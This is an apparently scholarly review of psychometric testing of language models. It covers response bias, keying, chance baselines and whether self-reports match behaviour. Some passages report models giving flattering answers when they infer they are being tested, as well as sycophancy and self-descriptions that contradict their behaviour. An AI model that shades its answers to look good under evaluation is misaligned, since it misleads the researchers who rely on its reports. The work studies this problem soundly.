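Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models 29 scales. Five of these measure the Big Five personality traits, with 300 items in total, and the other 24 measure attitudes to risk. The risk measures include questionnaires and tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 people for risk. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok.

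Lottery choices can be keyed like questionnaire items. If the riskier lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a model that consistently chooses the riskier lottery will switch letters, while one that chooses A regardless of content, as many did on the census questions, will keep answering A.

### How to separate trait from response bias

In the equation that Meyer and colleagues use, described in the first section, an answer is the sum of the scale midpoint $m$, the effect of the trait $\theta$, the response bias $b$ and noise. Let $F$ be a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any flipping. Over many items the noise mostly cancels out, which leaves

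$$F=\theta+b,\qquad R=2m-\theta+b.$$

Subtracting the two equations removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m.$$

Suppose an invented respondent averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point questionnaire and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.6, and adding this to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 3.6. Half the sum is 3.6, which is 0.6 above the midpoint, so the bias estimate is +0.6. The table compares this respondent with four others, and all its values are calculated.

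| Respondent | Forward-keyed average | Reverse-keyed average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented respondent | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Same trait, no bias | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Always "agree" (4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Always "strongly disagree" (1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Uniform responder (expected) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The invented respondent would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and 3.0, the midpoint, after flipping on one with only reverse-keyed items. The gap between those scores is twice the bias, so a researcher could make the same respondent look high or average on the trait by choosing which items to include.

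The two estimates are easy to mix up. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) corrected their earlier audit of simulated employees, which had measured the tendency to agree as the average on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items. That difference measures how well the answers follow the keying. With the right formula, GPT-5.4 mini's tendency to agree exceeded the human sample's by 0.21 standard deviations, down from 1.29 in the earlier audit.

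### Opposite correlations in models and people

The correlation between respondents' average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. On every Big Five trait, Meyer and colleagues found a negative correlation in people and a positive one in models.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
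|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Most of these were small, but one had 30 billion parameters. The correlations are weaker without these models but still present.

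Meyer and colleagues also report that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. These percentages are the correlations in another form. If noise is negligible, the correlation $\rho$ equals the bias variance minus the trait variance, divided by their sum, so the share due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$. For extraversion in models, this share is $(1+0.81)/2$, or about 90%.

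If 56 responders answered uniformly at random, the correlation would be near zero, with an SD of about 0.13 (calculated). The formula would then attribute half the variation to bias, which is this measure's chance baseline, even though random responders have neither a bias nor a trait. The models' correlations are all more than four SDs above zero, so random answering can't explain them.

Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a similar split on logic questions, with some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, is an unlikely cause because it should push every model towards agreement. The split counts against a single cause acting on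 all models in the same way, but different companies' training could still push models in different directions, and the study included no base models for comparison.

### Why reverse-keyed items lower Cronbach's alpha

As the first section showed, response bias alone can produce a high alpha when every item is keyed the same way and a negative alpha when the keying is balanced. The table shows how alpha changes between these two cases on an invented ten-item scale, where respondents differ only in bias and any two items keyed the same way correlate at 0.61. That correlation is the models' average on scales with all or nearly all items keyed one way, and the other figures are calculated.

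| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation between items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.74 |

If the respondents differed only in a trait, alpha would be 0.94 in every row.

The models' answers on the real scales closely followed the bias pattern. Across the 29 scales, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. On scales keyed almost entirely one way, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the correlations between items were close to zero and alpha was negative, falling to −0.52 on one risk task. In people, the correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items was much weaker (−0.41), and the items on balanced scales still correlated with each other.

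Meyer and colleagues asked the questions in ten ways, and the pattern held in all of them, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. It was about equally strong in smaller and larger models. Trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlations in the first table barely changed when the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation.

Reversing the order of the options for every item didn't help. It may change which end of the scale a model favours, but the model still favours the same end on every item. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, reversing the options on only half the items, which might cancel the bias without rewriting any questions. Balancing one feature may leave other biases in place. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examined the effects of the answer word, its position, its label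 and the verdict it stands for separately, and found the largest hidden effect where a balanced test appeared to show the least bias.

### Why a comparison with random answers misses this

Comparing strongly biased models with a uniform random responder would not reveal the bias. On scales keyed in one direction, these models answer consistently across reruns, have high alphas and score away from the midpoint. All of this is evidence against random answering, so it looks like evidence of a trait. On balanced scales, their scores match the chance mean and so look random, even though the answers are predictable. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately reveals the bias in both cases.

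### Bias in larger and proprietary models

Among the open models, bias declined only slightly with size. The correlations were between −0.14 and −0.25, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant (calculated), so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from size.

The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The correlation between their forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages was still positive, but there were only ten proprietary models, and Meyer and colleagues treat that result as descriptive.

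They also compared each model with the average of all the people, and every model was more biased than that average. On their index of average bias across personality and risk scales, the average person scored 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open models 0.48. Comparing models with individual people is fairer to the models, because opposite biases cancel out in an average. If half of a group leans towards agreement and the other half equally towards disagreement, the group's average shows no bias even though every member is biased.

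Bias was larger on the risk scales (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that this may be because training data contains more about personality tests than about risk measures. Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks didn't eliminate the bias.

### When models share a trait

The figure of 81–90% is the share of the variation between models that is due to bias. It doesn't mean that bias determines 81–90% of each answer, or that no model has a trait. In an invented example, a group of models all describe themselves as highly conscientious, with trait levels averaging 4.5 and an SD of 0.1. If their biases have an SD of 0.2, bias accounts for 80% of the variation between them. In a group of people with the same spread of biases but a trait SD of 0.6, bias accounts for 10% (both percentages are calculated). The share is higher for the models because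 their trait levels are more alike, not because they are more biased.

Some evidence suggests that real models are alike in this way. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons of base and chat models suggested that training had moved the scores in a socially desirable direction.

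But a strong shared trait can't fully explain the 56-model result, because most of those models had trait estimates near the midpoint. It may better explain the answers of some models, such as GPT-4, which averaged 4.50 on conscientiousness in the earlier study with 2,500 settings.

The trait estimate can also be distorted. Meyer and colleagues point out that the formula counts socially desirable answering as trait, even if the model is only giving answers that make it look good.

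Their choice to treat each model as one respondent, in its default state, also matters. In the Lithuanian audit in the previous section, the same model answered as many different employees, and agreement with forward-keyed items was associated with disagreement with reverse-keyed ones. The two results are compatible because the profiles gave each model different people to imitate. A model may be able to follow the keying when it plays a character, even if its default answers differ from other models' mainly in bias.

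Meyer and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, which could exaggerate a slight preference. A model that puts 51% on "agree" and 49% on "disagree" for every item would always answer "agree". The effect of keying persisted when they read the options' probabilities instead of generating text, and they think sampling is unlikely to change the result much.

### Individual reactions to words

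The "noise" in the equation is whatever remains of an answer after subtracting the trait and the bias. At temperature zero it isn't random, and it can include a model's own reaction to a particular item. In *Machine individuality* (April 2026), Kriegmair and Wulff measured such reactions using single words.

Ten open models rated about 107,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete each word is. Each model rated every word five times for each property, giving about 74.9 million ratings. The researchers split the variation in the ratings into four parts: differences between words that all models share, each model's tendency to rate everything high or low, differences specific to one model and one word, and random variation between repeats.

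A model that rates every word as more feminine than other models do has a bias. If it rates "nurse" as more feminine than they do but "engineer" as less so, it is reacting to the words. Such reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. In simulated data without such reactions, the share stayed below 0.033%.

Each model also had its own pattern of reactions. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's unusual ratings on one property from its unusual ratings on the other 13. These predictions worked 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as predicting one model's ratings from another's.

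This is compatible with the finding that bias explains most of the differences in personality scores. The 16.9% is a share of all the variation in the ratings, including the large differences between words, whereas the 81–90% is a share of the differences between models' averages. A model's own reactions to individual statements can cancel out in the average, so they need not add up to a trait such as neuroticism. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions predict what a model does outside the rating task.

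### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, mental health and wellbeing, and looked for what the differences between the models' scores had in common. A single principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. If the scores had been random and unrelated, the largest component would have accounted for about 8% (calculated).

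So the models weren't answering at random, but a general tendency to choose high numbers could also produce one large component. Plisiecki and colleagues instead think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how far it avoids socially desirable answers.

To test this, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 of the items. The component was more strongly linked to items about inner life and less strongly to socially desirable ones. The students' ratings explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so much of the variation could have other causes.

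The researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human. They then scored the models' ordinary answers on the items where this instruction had reduced disagreement between models, giving more weight to larger reductions. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the component. A fixed preference for high numbers can't easily explain this correlation, since such a preference should appear under both instructions.

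### Questionnaires designed for models

The closest thing to a reply to Meyer and colleagues is *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), by Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues. They accept the criticism of human questionnaires but argue that models may still have stable patterns of their own, and that finding them requires questionnaires designed for the purpose. Their questionnaire has two scales of 24 items. One covers claims that developers tend to discourage, such as distress, personal flaws and a desire for power. The other covers claims that developers tend to allow, such as warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning.

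The scales had alphas between 0.82 and 0.94 in the first round of testing, and scores correlated at 0.93 over eight months. But only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so two-thirds of any response bias enters the score. A bias as strong as the one Meyer and colleagues found on one-directional scales would by itself give an alpha of about 0.89 here (the two-thirds and the 0.89 are calculated). A stable bias would also make scores correlate over eight months.

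Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that their scores correlate at about 0.6 with a general tendency to agree, and that the same was true of the answers to the 45 questionnaires. They measured this tendency with two pairs of opposite statements. Adjusting for it reduced the correlation between their two scales from 0.36 to 0.03, but the correction is rough because it rests on only four items.

The comparison of base and chat versions of the same model is better evidence that the content of the questions affects the answers. Across 67 pairs, the chat versions scored an average of 0.20 higher on the warmth scale, which runs from 0 to 1, but only 0.04 higher on the distress scale. Both scales are keyed the same way, so a change in response bias alone should have moved them equally. The researchers had to present the questions differently to base models, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate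 the effect of training. The models with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when playing a human, which also suggests that they were using the content.

Even a stable pattern of self-description may not match behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and had each model answer them 30 times. The five resulting scales had alphas of at least 0.93. About half of the agree-or-disagree items in the original pool were reverse-keyed, but this alone doesn't rule out bias, because Contreras kept the items that correlated with each other and used the data to set their scoring direction.

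Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with these ratings. On caution, where the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

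*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) also found that models' scores on existing tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behaviour in practical tasks. Some of the correlations were negative.

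## What the cases share, and which comparisons to require

The seven cases involve various statistics, including totals, percentiles, standard deviations, entropy and Cronbach's alpha, but in each case a responder that ignores the questions could produce a similar result. The table lists that responder for each case and the evidence that exposed the problem.

| Case | Human scores compared with chance | Content-free responder with a similar result | What exposed it |
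|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five inventories | Close on extraversion and neuroticism, higher on the other three traits | Always the same option | Counting the raw answers; deleting the statement from the prompt |
| Dark traits and symptoms | Far lower on psychopathy, depression and anxiety | Uniform, or always the first option listed | The chance mean |
| Defining Issues Test | Pupils near or below chance, adults above | Always the same positions in the list | Noting the positions of the chosen statements |
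| Political tests | Usual comparison is with zero, which is also the chance mean | Uniform | Scoring a random respondent in the same way |
| Wellbeing scale | Higher, especially in the US | Mostly neutral | The spread of totals between reruns |
| Census questions | Close where people split evenly, far away elsewhere | Always the option labelled A | Rearranging the options |
| Inventories given to 56 models | Varies by scale | Biased towards one end of the scale | Averaging forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately |

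Uniform answering is the easiest baseline to calculate, but most of these models answered too predictably to fit it well, so ruling out random answering isn't enough.

### A procedure for checking a score

No single statistic would have revealed all seven problems. The comparison with people comes last in the following order because a human percentile only makes sense for a respondent who has answered the questions.

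1. Simulate several content-free responders and score them exactly like the model, with the same exclusions and retries.
2. Compare the model with each of them on the mean, the spread between reruns and the pattern of answers across items.
3. Shuffle the answer options and check whether the model still gives the same answers.
4. Average the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately.
5. Compare the score with human norms.

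### Simulating responders that ignore the questions

The simulated responders should include one that answers uniformly at random, one that always chooses the neutral option, one that always chooses the same label and one that always chooses the same position. If the study shuffled its options, the simulation should shuffle them in the same way.

It also helps to simulate a responder with the model's own habits. To do this, a researcher shuffles the model's raw answers among the items, scores the result and repeats this many times. Suppose a model answers ten items with seven 4s, two 3s and one 2. On the invented scale with seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, the shuffled answers have an average total of 32.4, close to the human mean of 32. If the model's real total is also about 32, the total is no evidence that the model read the items. (This check can't work on a scale with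 only forward-keyed items, because shuffling the answers doesn't change the total.)

Formulas are enough for ordinary sum-scores, but simulation is easier when the scoring involves rankings, unequal weights or rules for discarding answers. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with people, has a good example. It creates a random baseline by drawing answers uniformly from each item's options and scoring them the same way as every model's answers. It repeats this 1,000 times for the measure of how well answers track human averages.

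For its other measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the benchmark compares the uniform distribution directly with the human one. Averaging the distances of single random answers would give a misleading baseline. If people split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, the uniform distribution matches them perfectly, so its distance is 0. But any single answer puts all the weight on one option, so its Jensen–Shannon distance (one of the benchmark's two measures) is 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

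Exclusions and retries can also change the baseline. Suppose the software that reads a model's replies doesn't recognise "strongly agree", and the researchers repeat each question until they get a readable answer. A uniform responder's recorded answers then range from 1 to 4 and average 2.5 instead of 3. On ten forward-keyed items, the expected total falls from 30 to 25, so a model answering at random appears to have an unusually low level of the trait. A simulation that included the faulty software would show the same drop.

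### Comparing the mean, the spread and the item pattern

The mean and the spread between reruns can rule out some responders, but the answers to individual items are more informative. On a five-point scale, a uniform responder's average answer to one item over 20 reruns has an SD of 0.32, so about 95% of its item averages fall between 2.4 and 3.6 (calculated). A responder that always picks the same option has the same raw average for every item. If a model's item averages range from 1.5 to 4.5, its answers must depend on the items in some way.

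They may depend on quirks of wording, though, so it's also worth checking whether items meant to measure the same trait get similar scores. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did this with eight open models. They calculated what share of the variation in item scores comes from differences between traits, a statistic called eta-squared. Then they reassigned the items to traits at random 1,000 times to find out what share to expect by chance. For $K$ traits and $N$ items, the expected share is

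$$\frac{K-1}{N-1}.$$

For the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the chance value is 4/43, or 0.093. The models averaged 0.49, so their answers followed the traits. On a 40-item questionnaire about values, they averaged 0.53 against a chance value of 0.23, although one model scored slightly below chance.

A high eta-squared still doesn't show that a model has five separate traits. A model that just describes itself as a good person might average 4.2 on each of the four desirable traits and 1.8 on neuroticism, with an SD of 1 within each trait. Its eta-squared would be about 0.46 (calculated), close to the real models' average.

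Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made a similar check in their audit of simulated employees. They measured how closely the structure of each model's answers to a work-engagement questionnaire resembled that of human answers, and compared this with the resemblance after shuffling the items. For 10 of the 37 models, the resemblance was no better than shuffling would produce.

### How many answers a comparison needs

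A model's score may fail to differ from chance simply because the study is too small. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's average answer on a scale from 1 to 5 differs from 3. The usual approach is to choose enough answers for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size at the 5% significance level. For a difference $\delta$ and an SD of $\sigma$, the number of independent answers is about

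$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If the answers vary as much as uniform ones, $\sigma^2$ is 2. Detecting a shift of 0.5 then takes about 63 answers, and a shift of 0.25 about 250. With only 20 answers, a researcher would miss a real shift of 0.5 about 65% of the time (all calculated).

The answers have to be independent, and reruns of a model often aren't. In the earlier example with $\rho=0.9$, 200 answers to ten items were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. More reruns would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed $10/0.9$, or about 11. Reaching an effective number of 63 would take at least 57 different items.

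A non-significant result therefore doesn't establish that a model is answering at random. To show that a model's average is close to chance, a researcher should decide in advance how close is close enough, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. This is called an equivalence test. Showing that an average is within 0.5 of the midpoint takes about 69 independent answers for 80% power, if the true average is exactly 3 and $\sigma^2$ is again 2 (calculated). Passing this test still doesn't establish random answering, because the model may be neutral on everything or hold strong views that cancel out.

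Testing many scales causes the opposite problem. A uniform responder that takes 20 independent scales has a 64% probability of getting at least one score that differs significantly from chance at the 5% level. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value above its threshold.

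Suppose five traits have $p$-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Four are below 0.05. The first three corrected thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so only the first two traits pass.

Stricter thresholds require more data. To be sure of 80% power for a shift of 0.5 on any one of 20 scales, a researcher would need about 120 independent answers for that scale instead of 63. The simulation also has to be larger, because only two or three of 1,000 simulated scores would fall beyond the cutoff for the strictest threshold, 0.0025, too few to estimate a $p$-value accurately.

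### Why option order and keying both matter

Shuffling the options shows whether a model favours a position, but not whether it favours a label. Suppose a researcher asks each question twice, once with five options in the normal order and once in reverse. A responder that picks uniformly at random gives the same answer both times on 20% of the items, on average. One that always picks the first option never does, because its answer changes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But a responder that always picks "agree" gives the same answer both times on every item, so this test can't distinguish it from a careful reader with firm opinions.

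Researchers should report how often a model's answers match across orders, as well as the average over all orders. Averaging alone can hide a habit of choosing by position, because it can turn that habit into a score at the chance mean, as it did with GPT-3 on the Defining Issues Test.

Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items identifies a responder that always says "agree". *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* measured this tendency in three models and compared it with the answers of 1,015,342 people. The measure is twice the bias estimate that Meyer and colleagues later used. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, significantly outside the human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not significantly unusual. All three models are now obsolete, but the comparison with individual people is worth copying.

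Some questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, have no reverse-keyed items. A researcher can add them, but the new version would need its own human norms.

### VRIN and TRIN

Clinical psychologists have long used similar checks on people. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire for assessing personality and mental disorders, contains pairs of statements that are alike or opposite in meaning. Its Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) counts contradictory answers to these pairs. Its True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses only the opposite pairs and compares how often a person answers "true" to both statements with how often they answer "false" to both.

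The calculated example below uses a simplified version with 20 pairs of each kind.

| Respondent | Contradictions on 20 similar pairs | "True" to both minus "false" to both, on 20 opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 10 on average | 0 on average (SD 3.2) |
| Always "true" | 0 | +20 |
| Always "false" | 0 | −20 |

The similar pairs expose random answering and the opposite pairs expose a habit of agreeing or disagreeing, so the questionnaire needs both.

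In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used both scales on language models, giving parts of the 567-statement inventory to 41 models that answered as various invented people. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, and TRIN flagged its results as invalid. Without that check, a reader might have taken the model for a troubled but candid respondent. It scored above the average model on 13 of 15 scales for problems such as anxiety, depression and anger, and well below average on the scales for lying and defensiveness, where nearly all the items count "false" answers.

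VRIN also seemed to work. Most models had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, similar to people's, but models with VRIN scores above 80, the usual cutoff for people, gave untrustworthy results. Alpha was already falling at VRIN scores above 60, so Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest that models may need a lower cutoff.

The scores on the other scales can't be read as human percentiles, because the researchers calculated the norms from the models' own answers. A depression score of 50 means a model is average for a language model. If most models gave neutral or random answers, those answers would look normal.

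### Socially desirable answers

A model can pass all these checks by giving the answers that make it look good. To do so, it has to read the items and give opposite answers to "I am often late" and "I am always on time". Such answers are strong evidence against random answering because they are systematic, consistent and follow the keying, but they may not describe the model's behaviour.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all now superseded, and varied how many questions each prompt contained. These are GPT-4's scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

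| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

With 20 questions, every score moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.2 human SDs. Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred they were taking a personality test. When they showed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 five of the questions, the models identified the source with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

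The scores from single questions are nearer the midpoint, and the extraversion score equals the chance mean, but that doesn't make the answers more honest. GPT-4 may have been more neutral when it saw one question, or its preferences may have cancelled out. The scores for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness are more than four standard errors above chance (calculated), so the answers weren't uniformly random overall.

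Agreement bias can't fully explain the shift. When the researchers reworded every item so that agreeing lowered the trait score, the shift fell from about 1.2 human SDs to 0.54. Alpha was above 0.8 for every trait, so a check of internal consistency wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Newer models can still change their answers to look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered the same items twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, by about as much as people given similar instructions.

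The researchers then asked which of two equally desirable statements described the person better. This made it hard to choose a flattering answer, and the shifts became much smaller, although they didn't disappear in every model.

A uniform responder's scores wouldn't shift at all, so a small shift isn't enough to show that a format works. Okada and colleagues therefore also checked whether the scores still matched the personalities they had assigned. The match was usually weaker than with rating scales, but most correlations stayed above 0.5. A uniform responder's scores would have had a correlation of about zero.

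This experiment measures how much a model can distort its answers when told to, which may differ from how much it distorts them by default. The models are also playing characters, so the results can't show whether a model's ordinary self-description is accurate.

### Whether self-descriptions match behaviour

To test that, researchers have to compare questionnaire scores with what the models do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chat models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In people, for example, more self-control usually goes with less risk-taking.

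About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected at the usual threshold if the two were unrelated. The answers may therefore have had some connection with behaviour. However, only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from human research, and chance would give 50%, so the human meaning of a trait was almost useless for predicting the direction of a link.

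The largest Qwen model had 82% of its links in the expected direction and was the only one of the 12 with a result clearly above chance. With 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability that at least one would appear above chance by luck is 46% (calculated), but this model also did well in a later study, discussed below.

Instructions changed the self-descriptions much more than the behaviour. When Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose sharply, but their sycophancy barely changed.

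The behavioural tasks are adapted from psychology experiments, so they may be poor guides to ordinary conversations. Song and colleagues came closer to everyday use by taking real questions from users and advice columns, each with five possible replies, and measuring the probability each model assigned to each reply. People's ratings had already linked the replies to particular traits and values, so these probabilities gave each model a second profile to compare with its questionnaire profile.

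Two versions of the Big Five Inventory ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between the longer version and the reply-based profile was only 0.26. In the reply-based profiles, items for the same trait were no more alike than randomly grouped items.

Recognisable wording may explain much of the difference. The models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured, but not which trait a reply expressed. The researchers rewrote the Big Five items with less obvious wording, changing "is talkative", for example, to a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Eta-squared then fell from 0.49 to 0.24, so some of the consistency seems to come from the models recognising the trait and answering to match.

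But the replies were written in advance, so the method doesn't measure what a model would write freely. Studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and found that the self-reports of 25 models poorly predicted how they handled those scenarios. It also notes that some mismatches are reasonable. A model that says it usually puts the other person's view first may still refuse when that view is harmful.

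A language model's self-description can look more accurate than it is when language models judge its replies. Contreras's questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour barely predicted human ratings of the replies. Contreras also had language models rate the same replies, and on responsiveness the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with their ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Language models may have learned similar descriptions of a responsive assistant, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that the self-descriptions are accurate.

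### The best evidence that some scores are valid

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for these questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests to 18 models. Each model completed them 1,250 times, with varied instructions and short personal descriptions such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli".

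If two questionnaires both measure extraversion, runs with high extraversion scores on one should also have high extraversion scores on the other. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large model trained to follow instructions. It was close to zero for the base versions of Llama 2, as it would be for random answers. The larger instruction-trained models also reproduced many human patterns, such as a link between low agreeableness and aggression.

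Response bias could raise some of these correlations, but it would tend to raise correlations between different traits too. In GPT-4o, correlations between matching traits averaged 0.48 higher than those between different traits, above the researchers' threshold of 0.40. In GPT-3.5, the difference was 0.28, below the threshold.

These results are hard to explain unless the models' answers depend on the content of the items. But they mainly concern how scores vary when the prompt changes, and a model could reproduce that variation using learned information about what kinds of people exist. They don't establish that a chatbot's default score describes the chatbot. The aggression scores also come from questionnaires, so the model may only be reproducing the expectation that agreeable people deny being aggressive.

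Serapio-García and colleagues did find that assigning a personality to a model also changed the social media posts it wrote. St John's College, Cambridge, announced the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 in an article titled *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*. There, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well a given evaluation predicts real behaviour. That is a more modest claim than saying that personality tests work on language models in general.

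In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also reported mostly valid answers from two GPT and two Llama models, all now superseded. Their 13 items were about shopping recommendations on Amazon. To make the runs differ, they filled in a random answer to one question, then had the model answer the rest while showing it all the earlier answers.

That method needs another content-free baseline, a responder that copies its first answer throughout. All 13 items are positive, so copying would give a perfect alpha. But it would also make usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy impossible to tell apart, and the models generally distinguished between them. Pure copying therefore can't explain the results, but partial copying could have inflated them.

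The best evidence of a link with behaviour comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They suspected that earlier studies had failed because the Big Five traits are too broad and predict specific actions only weakly, even in people. So they asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they would test, such as how carefully each model intended to flip cards in a risky game.

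When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is within the range found in people. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, with only 3 of 88 correlations significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was again among the most consistent, at 0.72, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation across the tasks was −0.53, so the average doesn't reliably predict the correlation for any single model.

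A model that can see its earlier answers may act to match them, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test in separate conversations. The link collapsed for sycophancy, which depended heavily on the immediate prompt. It held for honesty and implicit bias, where the models behaved much more consistently between conversations. But the link for implicit bias ran in the wrong direction. Within a single conversation, a model tended to give more stereotyped answers in the runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias.
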